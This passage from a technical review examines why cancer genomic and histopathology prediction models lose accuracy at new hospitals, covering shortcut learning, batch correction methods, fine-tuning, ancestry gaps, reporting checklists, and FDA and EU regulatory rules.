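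An analyst can also misattribute the loss by choosing the wrong factorisation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) simulated data in which only P(y | x) had changed. Factoring into P(x) and P(y | x) correctly assigned none of the loss to P(x), but factoring into P(y) and P(x | y) assigned some to both parts. The factorisation into P(y) and P(x | y) suits a batch effect, as explained earlier, while the one into P(x) and P(y | x) suits a change in treatment.

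Another check is to train a simple model on the target data, using cross-validation. If it also does badly, the new data may hold too little information for any transfer method to help much. Shin and colleagues did this for a model that identifies cell types from images. Classifiers transferred from the training data had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.195 on the new data, while classifiers trained within the new data reached 0.27 to 0.35. Both did poorly, so much of the difficulty was in the task. The accuracy of the classifiers trained within the new data is probably overestimated, because cells from the same tissue section could be in both the training and test folds.

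### A limit on the target error

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on how badly a classifier can do on a new distribution. A model's error on the target is at most its error on the source, plus a term for how different the two populations look to models of that type, plus the smallest combined error that any one such model could have on both:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

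Here h is the model, and ε_S and ε_T are its error rates. Any two models of the type under consideration may disagree at different rates on source and target patients. The largest such difference, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single model can reach.

If the source error is 5%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%, but it could be much lower, such as 3%. For deep networks, this bound is often too high to be useful. A flexible network can usually learn some pattern that separates the data from two laboratories, which pushes ½ d towards 100%.

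The bound is useful mainly for showing what a developer can and cannot fix. Better training on the source cohort reduces only the first term, the source error. Aligning the two cohorts can reduce the second term, the difference between their profiles, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. But if the same profile means relapse at one hospital and cure at the other, no single model can be right at both, and λ is large even if the cohorts' profiles look alike. Estimating λ requires labels from the target cohort. Alignment can increase λ by removing differences that the model needs for prediction.

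### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The hospital signatures described earlier are the best-known example in tissue slides. *XDEEP-MSI* (2021) describes another, in a model that predicts microsatellite instability. After the model generalised poorly, its developers suspected bias and found that its features depended on which project, patient and glass slide the tissue came from. Some slides held small pieces of tissue from many patients, all with the same label, so the model could predict the label by recognising the slide. Retraining the model to ignore these signals reduced the dependence on project from 0.17 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 means none. The dependence persisted for slides with only one label, because the data provide no way to separate the effect of the slide from that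 of the disease.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, deliberately created such shortcuts. They used four two-class tasks in skin, breast and lung tissue, each with slides from two hospitals, and varied how strongly class and hospital were linked in the training data. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. With equal numbers in each group, V = 0.5 means that 75% of the malignant slides come from hospital A and 75% of the benign ones from hospital B. They kept the number of training slides constant, and class and hospital were never linked in the test slides.

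Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, across models and datasets. Since only the training mix changed, this is direct evidence that classifiers use hospital signals stored in pretrained features. The size of the effect varied. On breast cancer subtypes, with one tile-pooling method, balanced accuracy averaged over all values of V was 89% with CONCH features and 62% with KAIKO features. That average does not measure robustness alone, because a model that was weak even without the link would also score low.

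Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data may not determine which model is right. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out source data. Models trained identically except for the random numbers used to start training can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found this in medical imaging, genomics and several other fields.

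In a hypothetical example, two genes rise and fall together in the source cohort. One drives relapse, and the other responds to a chemical that the source hospital uses. A model that relies on the first gene and a model that relies on the second both have an AUC of 0.80 there, and no test on source patients could distinguish them. At a hospital that does not use the chemical, the first model still has an AUC of 0.80, but the second model's AUC is 0.50.

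*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability under four simulated stains. Their AUCs with the original stain ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The correlation between a model's AUC and its measured robustness was −0.28, so AUC accounted for about 8% of the variation in robustness. Picking the model with the highest AUC is therefore a poor way to find one that tolerates a new stain.

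Testers can check for underspecification without target labels by training the same model several times with different random starts and comparing the predictions for the new patients. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of patients, their average error is at least 10%. Agreement does not show that the models are accurate, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

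### Batch signals in pretrained features

Pretraining can favour shortcuts based on batch signals, even though it draws on far more laboratories than any single clinical cohort. As noted earlier, this can happen in networks that predict hidden gene values. It can also happen in slide models, which are commonly pretrained to give two crops of the same image similar features. Both crops have the same stain, so encoding the stain helps the model match them unless the developers vary the colours during training.

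The hospital signal can be strong enough to determine how a model's features group. According to BIFOLD, Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node tissue divided mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's divided first by tumour versus normal tissue and then by hospital. de Jong and colleagues found that the medical centre influenced the whole feature space, not only near neighbours.

The type of pretraining seems to matter. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, the features of the two models trained on images and text, CONCH and KEEP, contained less information about the hospital than those of the four models trained on images alone. BIFOLD also lists models trained on images and text among the most robust. This is plausibly because pathologists describe the disease and rarely the stain, so matching images to their text favours features of the disease. The models also differ in size and training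 data, so the comparison does not prove that text is the cause.

Matching images to gene expression may not have the same benefit, because expression data have their own batch effects. *A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (2025) trained models to pair tissue images with expression profiles. How well the models retrieved the right profile was closely related to how well the expression data mixed across batches. Breast and colon samples had strong batch effects, while lung samples, all from patients with pulmonary fibrosis, had very weak ones. The cancers vary more biologically, so some of the measured batch effect may have been biological variation.

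A classifier can ignore hospital information in its features, so finding that information does not explain why accuracy fell. A tester who has labels for some patients in the new cohort can compare the model's scores between hospitals among patients with the same label and similar stage, subtype and tumor purity. If the scores still differ, the hospital information is probably affecting the predictions.

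## Adapting a model to a new cohort

Developers can try to restore a model's accuracy once they know why it fell. Some methods need no data from the new hospital, while others need unlabelled samples or labelled data from a few or many patients. Methods that use more of the hospital's data and labels can correct more kinds of shift, but they also overfit more easily.

### Remedies that need no target data

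The simplest remedy is to train on more varied cohorts. If a gene's reading reflects the laboratory rather than the disease, it will probably predict the outcome in some cohorts and not in others, so a model trained on all of them gives it less weight. Wang and colleagues, for example, made PRTS slightly more accurate by giving it several reference cohorts instead of one.

Domain generalisation methods go further and use the cohort labels during training. One of those that Pfisterer and colleagues tested fits a survival model to each source cohort and treats its coefficients as

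θ_k = θ_common + γ_k × θ_specific,

where γ_k is the size of the effect specific to cohort k. It then makes predictions with θ_common alone. The researchers compared such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all source patients. The table gives C-indices on the target.

| Source and target | Ordinary training | Best domain generalisation method | Method chosen on source data |
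|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma trial to routine care | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Squamous to non-squamous lung cancer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lung cancer, some treatment groups to others | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Younger to older lymphoma patients | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Lower-risk to high-risk lymphoma patients | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The third column shows the method that did best on the target, which a developer could not know in advance. With the method chosen on source data, domain generalisation clearly helped in one case and did worse than ordinary training in three. This comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because its result is also the better of two models on the target. Domain generalisation helped more when the shift was larger. When the researchers removed trials from the lung cancer training data to make it less like the target, performance fell by 0.07 with ordinary training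 and by 0.04 with domain generalisation. These models used only about five clinical variables, so the results may not apply to models that use thousands of genes.

Rank-based inputs remove some laboratory effects before the model receives the data. PurIST, a classifier for pancreatic cancer, compares eight pairs of genes within each tumour. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, give its formula for the probability that a tumour is basal-like, the more aggressive of two subtypes:

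P(basal-like) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ)])

Here xᵢ is 1 if the first gene of pair i has the higher reading and 0 otherwise. No xᵢ changes if a laboratory's protocol doubles every reading, but xᵢ may flip if the protocol raises the reading of only one gene in the pair, so ranks do not protect against batch effects that differ between genes.

Like the gene-pair replacement for PAM50, PurIST classifies each patient independently of the others. Yasar and colleagues compared it with a rule that standardises each gene within the cohort and then picks the subtype whose signature genes have the higher average. In 150 TCGA tumours, that rule classified 51% as basal-like and PurIST classified 21%. In all 44 disagreements, the rule classified the tumour as basal-like and PurIST did not. A rule based on cohort averages has no fixed reference for how common each subtype should be.

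### Training with randomly hidden genes

Hospitals often sequence different sets of genes, and a model that expects 197 of them cannot directly use a panel of 22. Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, built a survival model for this problem. It converts each gene's value separately into 128 numbers and then combines only the genes that the laboratory measured. During training, it also hides a random number of genes from each patient's profile on every pass,

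k ~ Uniform{0, 1, …, ⌊f × d⌋},

where d is the number of genes and f is the largest share it may hide, set at one half. The researchers trained the model on TCGA and tested it on four outside cohorts. The C-indices below come from averaging the predictions of five models, one for each cross-validation fold.

| Outside cohort | Patients | Best of six other methods | SHIFT without hiding genes | SHIFT with hiding |
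|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, CPTAC | 93 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| Glioblastoma, Germany | 138 | 0.557 | 0.501 | 0.567 |
| Squamous lung, CPTAC | 101 | 0.582 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Squamous lung, United States | 102 | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.570 |

The glioblastoma cohorts had no missing variables, so the gains there must have another source. Hiding genes probably stops the model from depending on any one of them. The American lung cohort had only 22 of the 197 genes, and SHIFT only equalled a standard Cox regression that filled in each missing gene with its TCGA average. The method of filling in missing values made a large difference, however, as a random survival forest scored 0.553 with averages and 0.437 with values from similar patients.

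Even the best of these scores is close to chance, and cohorts of about 100 patients are too small to establish differences of 0.01 or 0.02. The choice of f also weakens the result. Yavuz and colleagues chose one half because it performed most consistently across cohorts, including the outside ones. On TCGA validation data alone, one quarter scored at least as well for both cancers. With that setting, hiding genes would still have helped in three outside cohorts, but it would have lowered the C-index in the CPTAC lung cohort from 0.597 to 0.573.

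Such a model can also learn from incomplete cohorts. Adding the 102 American patients to the training data raised the C-index on the CPTAC lung cohort from 0.602 to 0.629. The gain disappeared when the researchers averaged only the three models with the best validation scores.

### Aligning unlabelled samples

If the new hospital can supply unlabelled profiles, a developer can adjust them to resemble the source. ComBat, the most common method, assumes that each laboratory shifts and stretches each gene's readings. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, write the model as

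y_ijg = α_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg,

where y_ijg is the reading of gene g in sample j from batch i, α_g is the gene's overall average, γ_ig is the batch's shift, δ_ig its stretch and ε_ijg the remaining variation. The corrected reading is

y*_ijg = (y_ijg − α_g − γ_ig) / δ_ig + α_g,

with estimates in place of the unknown quantities. A batch of ten patients gives poor estimates for any single gene, so ComBat pulls each gene's shift and stretch towards values typical of that batch. Some versions add a term for known biological differences, which can cause the false group differences described earlier if the developer supplies the outcome.

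CORAL aligns the way genes vary together. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖AᵀC_T A − C_S‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. One solution is A = C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(1/2). The first factor removes the target's correlations and the second adds the source's. (Many descriptions transform the source instead.) For 50 genes, each covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, so a cohort of 150 patients estimates it imprecisely.

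Adversarial alignment trains three networks together. An encoder E turns each profile into features, a predictor F uses them to predict the outcome, and a discriminator D uses them to predict the cohort. In a common form, the objective is

min over E and F, max over D: L_outcome(F(E(x)), y) − λ L_cohort(D(E(x)), cohort).

Both L terms are errors. The discriminator lowers its error, while the encoder raises that error by removing whatever distinguishes the cohorts. The constant λ sets how strongly the encoder does this. Some methods that connect cell lines with tumours work this way.

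All three methods can remove real biological differences when the cohorts differ in subtype mix. Suppose a gene averages 8 in subtype A and 4 in subtype B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and two laboratories measure it identically. Half the source patients have subtype A, so the source average is 6, and a model that assigns tumours above 6 to subtype A and the rest to subtype B is 98% accurate. At the target hospital, 90% of patients have subtype A and the average is 7.6. Aligning the target with the source moves that average to 6, so the model now assigns any tumour that originally measured below 7.6 to subtype B. It therefore misclassifies 34% of the subtype A tumours, and accuracy drops to 69%.

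The patients are still in the same order on this gene, so the error would not show up in the AUC. With many genes, stretching or mixing them can also damage the ranking. An adversarial encoder has the same problem, because it can hide the difference in subtype mix only by discarding information about subtype. It is safer to estimate the laboratory effect from comparable patients, such as those with subtype A tumours in both cohorts, or from samples that both laboratories have measured.

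Sometimes no correction can separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the cancer. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, most controls came from one hospital and the cancer cases came mainly from two others.

### Two tests of alignment

Yasar and colleagues tested alignment on pancreatic cancer subtypes, using models trained on 140 CPTAC patients and tested on 150 from TCGA. An ensemble of their three best models had an AUC of 0.961 without further alignment (95% interval 0.927 to 0.987), 0.918 with CORAL (0.873 to 0.957) and 0.870 with ComBat (0.816 to 0.916). The AUC of a small neural network fell the most with ComBat, to 0.796.

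Yasar and colleagues conclude that the corrections removed differences between subtypes along with differences between cohorts. There was little batch effect to remove. On the genes that define the subtypes, a domain classifier had an AUC of only 0.58, and cohort explained 1% of the variance, compared with 33% for subtype.

Even the "naive" models had some alignment, though, because they standardised each gene within each cohort, which removes simple differences in mean and spread. The subtype labels came from the same kind of standardisation, which may have biased the results towards that approach. The cohorts also had similar proportions of classical tumours (57% and 49%), so the mechanism in the example above probably explains little of the loss. The study supports measuring the batch effect before correcting it, but it is weaker evidence that ComBat is generally harmful.

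Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to the features of tissue slides, treating each hospital as a batch. In TCGA colon cancer, this lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.96 to 0.51 with features from a network pretrained on pathology images. With a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, the AUC only fell to 0.89, perhaps because the hospital signal lay in combinations of features, which ComBat does not correct.

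They then trained models on the TCGA slides and tested them on 104 CPTAC patients.

| Predicted alteration | AUC in CPTAC, uncorrected | AUC in CPTAC, with ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability | 0.853 | 0.815 |
| *BRAF* mutation | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| *TP53* mutation | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| *KRAS* mutation | 0.603 | 0.522 |

The margins of error were between 0.11 and 0.18, so none of these changes is clear evidence of benefit or harm. Only 15 of the patients had a *BRAF* mutation. Removing the hospital signal evidently does not guarantee better predictions at a new hospital. It did cast doubt on one result within TCGA. The AUC for response to treatment in stomach cancer fell from 0.680 to 0.554 after correction, although with so few patients the fall could be due to chance.

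Alignment without labels still uses data from the new patients. In *Predicting response to enzalutamide and abiraterone in metastatic prostate cancer*, de Jong, Danyi and colleagues (2023) aligned a Dutch expression dataset with 77 American patients and then tested their model on those same patients. Patients whom the model classed as good responders lived a median of 1,017 days, compared with 589 for the others. As with standardisation over a whole cohort, this result applies only to hospitals that process patients in batches. Their model based on DNA damage and previous treatment needed no alignment and separated patients about as well, with median survival of 1,037 and 530 days.

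### Using labels from the target

With labels, a developer can change the predictions directly. The table shows how many parameters each remedy would fit in a small network with 200 gene inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output.

| Remedy | Numbers fitted | Can it improve the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the intercept | 1 | No |
| Recalibrate the intercept and slope | 2 | No |
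| Refit the last layer | 65 | Yes |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 34,049 | Yes |

Recalibration fits the intercept and slope described earlier and uses them to correct the predicted probabilities. Even fitting only the intercept can overfit a small cohort. If 5 of 20 patients relapse, the 95% interval for the relapse rate is about 11% to 48%, and a corrected intercept is similarly uncertain. Estimating the slope takes more patients. Flexible methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps, can fit chance fluctuations in a small cohort.

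Yasar and colleagues show that a small labelled sample from the new cohort can be useful. For each patient, their model listed every subtype it could not rule out, with a target of including the right one 95% of the time. When the cut-offs were set on CPTAC patients, the lists from the best of four methods included the right subtype for only 85% of TCGA patients. Setting the cut-offs on 37 labelled TCGA patients instead raised this to 98% among the other TCGA patients, averaged over 20 random splits, but 61% of patients got no single answer. With a target of 80%, the lists included the right subtype for 89% of patients, and only 7% got no single answer.

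Refitting the last layer can restore a ranking if the pretrained features still contain the signal. With 64 features and 20 patients, though, the layer can usually reproduce any set of labels exactly. A penalty can keep it close to the original:

error on the target patients + λ × Σ(w − w_source)²

With a large λ, the source weights change little, and with λ near zero, the model is effectively trained from scratch. This approach suits a target cohort in which all but a few genes have the same relationship to the outcome as in the source cohort.

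Full fine-tuning can also change the features, which may be necessary if the new assay distorts them. Developers limit overfitting with a low learning rate and few passes through the data, but they also need labelled patients to choose those settings. In-context models do not change any weights, and PRTS gained accuracy from 20 labelled patients in the new cohort.

An adapted model needs to be tested on patients who were not used to adapt it. A last layer fitted to 20 patients could have an AUC of 1.00 on those patients and 0.50 on the next 20. A hospital with 120 labelled patients could adapt the model on 60 and test it on the other 60. Alternatively, it could cross-validate the whole adaptation, including the choice between ComBat, recalibration and fine-tuning. A final version adapted on all 120 would still need to be tested on later patients.

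### Patients from under-represented ancestry groups

A new cohort can also be a patient group that makes up a small share of the source collection. By genetic ancestry, TCGA's patients are 80.5% European American, 9.2% African American and 6.1% East Asian American. *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020) examines how this imbalance affects accuracy and whether transfer learning helps.

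They began with 1,600 prediction tasks, which combined 40 cancers or groups of cancers, two kinds of data (gene expression and protein levels), four survival outcomes and five time limits. They kept the 447 tasks with at least five African American and five European American patients in each outcome class. Of these, they kept the 224 in which a network trained on both groups had an AUC above 0.65. The network for expression data had the dimensions given above. They compared three training schemes:

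- Mixture learning trains one model on both groups.
- Independent learning trains a separate model for each group.
- Transfer learning trains a model on European Americans and then adapts it to African Americans.

| Scheme | Mean AUC, European American | Mean AUC, African American |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transfer | – | 0.69 |

Transfer learning therefore closed about a third of the 0.06 gap left by mixture learning. Gao and Cui report a larger effect because they first average the mixture and independent results for each group. Their measure, applied to the means in the table, gives a gap of about 0.095, which transfer learning cuts to 0.03. But that average includes independent learning, which did very badly for African Americans and which a developer who could pool the data would have little reason to use. By their measure, the gap exceeded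 0.05 in 142 tasks, and transfer learning reduced it in 125 of those. Results were similar in two further tasks, one on East Asian Americans with stomach cancer and one on multiple myeloma patients from outside TCGA.

Several choices in the study favoured transfer learning. The researchers tried three transfer methods on each task and reported the best AUC, but made only one attempt with each of the other schemes. Averaging over 224 tasks does not remove this advantage, because picking the best of three results raises the score in every task. The transfer models also trained on all the European American patients, whereas the mixture models trained on only the two-thirds in their training folds. These advantages could account for much of the 0.02 gain over mixture learning.

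The 0.06 gap may also be an overestimate, because keeping only tasks with a high overall AUC favours those in which the model did well by luck on the test patients, who were mostly European American.

The test groups were often tiny. With five African American patients in each class and an AUC of 0.69, the formula given earlier yields a standard error of about 0.17. One task had 43 African American patients, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 if the classes are roughly equal. The researchers repeated the random split 20 times, but this does not add patients. Many tasks also reuse the same patients with a different time limit, so the 224 results are far from independent.

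Gao and Cui attribute the gap to small numbers of patients and to differences between the groups' data. In simulations, mixture learning produced a gap only when both were present. With 260 patients in each group, no scheme left a significant gap, even when the genes had different effects in the two groups. Their evidence that the real groups differ is weaker. In the median task, 10% of genes or proteins differed between groups at the 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce 5%. Regression coefficients fitted separately to each group had a median correlation of 0.04, but with about 200 inputs and a few dozen patients, two random samples of the same population could also disagree that much.

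Patients' ancestry also correlates with the hospital that supplied their samples. Howard and colleagues found that only one large contributor of TCGA breast cancer slides supplied mostly patients with African ancestry. In colon cancer, Murchan and colleagues could predict recorded race from slides with an AUC of 0.835. After they corrected the features for hospital, without using race in the correction, the AUC fell to 0.471. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* notes that gene expression also varies between TCGA's hospitals. *Integrative modeling identifies genetic ancestry-associated molecular correlates in human cancer* adds that variation in tumour purity can expose comparisons of ancestry groups to bias from hidden differences in how hospitals collected and processed samples.

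Part of the gap in model accuracy between ancestry groups in TCGA may come from differences between hospitals or the treatments patients received there. Fine-tuning on African American patients would also adapt a model to the hospitals that treated them. Because Gao and Cui split patients at random, the same hospitals could appear in both the training and test data. A stronger test would compare ancestry groups within each hospital, and would test the model at different hospitals from those used to adapt it, but few TCGA cancers have enough patients for that.

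Two later studies come from the same laboratory, so neither is an independent replication. Gao and Cui (2024), in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, used 500 inherited DNA variants and facts such as age, smoking or family history to predict who had cancer. Models in this field are often less accurate outside the population they were trained on. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) cites a schizophrenia model whose accuracy fell by more than half in non-European populations.

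| Training | AUC for lung cancer, East Asian | AUC for prostate cancer, African American |
|---|---|---|
| European model, unchanged | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Both groups, mixed | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Own group only | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Deep transfer | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression transfer | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The first four rows are deep networks. For Europeans, the mixed networks reached 0.72 for lung cancer and 0.75 for prostate cancer, so transfer almost closed the gap in prostate cancer. This is better evidence than the 2020 study provides. The test sets held about 216 East Asian and 325 African American people, and the researchers used a single fine-tuning method. However, predicting inherited risk is a different problem from predicting how an existing tumour will behave.

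Li and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, returned to TCGA with 18 survival tasks in breast, kidney and uterine cancer. They treated ancestry as continuous and placed each patient on a genetic map. For each patient of African ancestry in the test set, the in-context model TabPFN read one of three sets of labelled patients. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the AUCs were:

- 0.67 with all the African-ancestry patients available for training;
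- 0.66 with the 100 genetically closest patients, Black or white;
- 0.69 with those 100 plus others whose tumour profiles resembled theirs.

The third set was best in 10 tasks, the first in 6 and the second in 2. Results varied widely between random splits, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.19. The study included no model trained on all patients, so it cannot show whether the method beats simple pooling.

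The published counts also cast doubt on the breast cancer labels. Li and Cui list 397 of 965 patients as having died within two years, but about 90% of the breast cancer patients in Yousefi and colleagues' work had no recorded death. Patients whose follow-up ended early may have been counted as deaths, in which case the six breast cancer tasks partly measure length of follow-up.

Transfer learning is worth testing for an under-represented group by comparing it with a model trained on everyone and reporting results and uncertainty intervals separately for each group. Gao and Cui consider transfer learning only a partial solution and call for more minority participants in clinical studies.

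### Choosing a remedy from the cause

The developer should start with the remedy that addresses the diagnosed cause and needs the least target data. A remedy that needs more target data is worth using only if it performs better on target patients whose data were not used to fit either remedy.

| Diagnosed cause | First remedy | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| The new panel lacks some genes | A model trained with hidden genes, compared with filling in source averages | Nothing |
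| The laboratory changes the overall scale of readings | Within-sample ranks | Nothing |
| The laboratory shifts each gene differently, and the patient mix is similar | ComBat or simple standardisation, with stored settings | Unlabelled samples |
| The same shift, but the patient mix differs | Alignment on matched patients or on samples measured at both laboratories | Known subtypes or shared samples |
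| Predicted risks are too high, too low or too extreme, but the ranking holds | Recalibration | Labels, ideally from 100 or more patients with the outcome |
| The genes predict the outcome differently | A refitted last layer, then fine-tuning | Dozens to hundreds of labels |
| A patient group is rare in the source | Pooled training, then transfer | Labels from that group, at several hospitals |
| The sample has lost the signal | A better sample or another assay | New measurements |

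When several causes are present, recalibration and the choice of a decision threshold should come after alignment and fine-tuning, which both change a model's scores.

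## Approving a model and watching it in use

Adapting a model produces a new model, so the old test results no longer apply. Before doctors act on its predictions, the laboratory director needs evidence that the same sample gives the same answer twice. Doctors need to know how accurate the model is for patients like theirs, and whether it improves on the test they already use. If a company sells the model, a regulator reviews its evidence. Even an accurate model may not help patients, because its predictions may not change anyone's treatment. To find out, researchers have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the model, or ideally compare patients' outcomes in a randomised trial.

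### Checking a paper with TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two checklists help readers find faults in an accuracy claim. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report about a prediction model, though a paper can report every item and still describe a bad model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging the work itself, 16 on how the developers built the model and 18 on how they tested it. A study can do badly on the first part and well on the second, because a careful test of a badly built model still gives a trustworthy score.

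Suppose a paper presents a network that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. The developers pretrained it on public expression profiles and fine-tuned it on patients from two hospitals, where 80 of 400 relapsed. They report an AUC of 0.94 on a random fifth of the records and 0.88 at a third hospital, and recommend the model for deciding on chemotherapy before surgery. The checklists direct a reader to these details:

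| TRIPOD+AI item | PROBAST+AI question | What the developers did | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3b), inputs (9b) | Are the inputs available when doctors would use the model? (2.4) | Included the number of cancerous lymph nodes found at surgery | Doctors do not know this number before surgery |
| Preprocessing (7) | Does the preprocessing match the intended use? (applicability) | Standardised each hospital's profiles together | The result does not apply to a patient whose sample arrives alone |
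| Class imbalance (13) | Did the developers avoid leakage? (4.5) | Copied each relapsed patient's record three times, then split the records | The same patients are in the training and test sets |
| Missing data (11) | Did they handle incomplete follow-up properly? (4.3) | Dropped 60 patients at the third hospital who had not relapsed but had under five years of follow-up | The relapse rate is probably too high |
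| Sample size (10), intervals (23a) | Was the test large enough? (4.2) | Tested on the other 90 patients there, 18 of whom relapsed, and gave no interval | The 95% interval is about 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Performance measures (12e) | Did they check calibration? (4.7) | Reported only the AUC | The predicted risks may be wrong |
| Differences between datasets (16, 20c) | Do the test patients represent the intended ones? (1.3) | Did not compare stage, treatment or assay | Nobody can tell how hard the test was |

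Copying the relapsed patients' records is the most serious problem. Each relapsed patient has four records, so one in the test set has a 99% chance of having a copy in the training set, which makes the AUC of 0.94 nearly useless. The copying also raised the share of relapses from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of relapse by four. A patient whose true risk is 20% would therefore get a prediction of about 50%, and this error would not show up in the AUC at the third hospital.

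The third hospital's result is free of that leakage, but it has other faults. After the exclusions, 18 of 90 patients relapsed, or 20%. If none of the 60 excluded patients relapsed within five years, the true rate was 18 of 150, or 12%. The lymph-node count is a problem of applicability, and the model might still be useful after surgery. Moons and colleagues allow such judgements, and one "no" answer does not automatically mean a high risk of bias.

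Neither list has a question about whether the test patients' profiles were in the pretraining data, so a reader of genomic papers should add one. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* provides a system for scoring how completely a paper reports its methods, but a high score is not evidence that the model is accurate.

### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software that companies sell. Normally, a company needs a new review before it makes a significant change to its model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to get future changes authorised in advance. The FDA issued this final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan lists the specific changes, gives a protocol for making and testing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

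A company's plan for updating its model might allow retraining for a new sequencer if the AUC on reserved test data falls by no more than 0.01. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original. If each update were compared only with the previous version, ten updates that each lowered the AUC by 0.01 would all pass, even though the total drop would be 0.10. The company should also commit to not releasing an update that fails its tests for a reason the company cannot resolve.

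A change must stay within the model's intended use, so a company could not use a plan to extend a breast cancer model to ovarian cancer. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, sets the same limit.

The guidance on change plans tells companies to keep test data away from the developers, but does not require the data to come from new hospitals. FDA researchers found that reusing one test set for every update can make the measured AUC substantially higher than the true one. A method called Thresholdout, which limits what developers learn from each test, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

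The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals more directly with independent cohorts. It recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that companies name the pretraining dataset and report results by site and equipment. It was still a draft in July 2026, and the FDA's guidance agenda puts the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". Even final FDA guidance is not binding, though a company that doesn't follow it needs another way to convince the reviewers.

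Many genomic tests never go through FDA review because the laboratory that designs the test also runs it. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, and the FDA withdrew it that September. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) still require these laboratories to establish a test's accuracy and precision before reporting results. CLIA does not require an independent cohort or proof that the test helps patients. Some states add their own reviews. The ruling does not exempt a company that sells software to other laboratories from FDA regulation.

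### Rules in the European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that makes predictions from patients' samples. Tests for diagnosing or staging cancer, and tests for matching patients to a drug, are in class C, the second-highest risk class. An independent auditor (a notified body) must assess them. The manufacturer has to show that the marker is linked to the disease, that the test measures it reliably and that the results are accurate in the intended patients. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence after release. Class C tests on sale under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. Hospitals can make tests for their own use under lighter rules.

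The AI Act adds duties for AI in products that need assessment by a notified body, including duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed removing most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices and diagnostics. Manufacturers should therefore check the amended text before relying on either date. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

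| Rule | Status | Does it require an independent cohort? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change plans | Final, not binding | No, but it recommends separate test data |
| FDA guidance on AI device lifecycles | Draft, not binding | No, but it recommends test data from other sites |
| CLIA, for laboratory-developed tests | In force | No |
| EU In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation | In force, with transition periods | It requires evidence of clinical performance, but not explicitly from new hospitals |
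| EU AI Act, duties for diagnostics | August 2027 in the original text, with changes proposed | It requires independent test data, but not explicitly from new hospitals |

A model can therefore reach patients legally without a test at any hospital like the one that is about to use it.

### Silent trials

A hospital can fill that gap with a silent trial of its own, recording the model's predictions on live cases without using them. The trial has four steps:

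1. Freeze the model, preprocessing and cut-off, and decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would be good enough.
2. Connect the model to the hospital's live data and store each prediction before the reference result arrives.
3. Include every case that the model would receive in practice, even poor samples.
4. Compare the predictions with the reference results, and count how often the model gave no answer or gave it too late.

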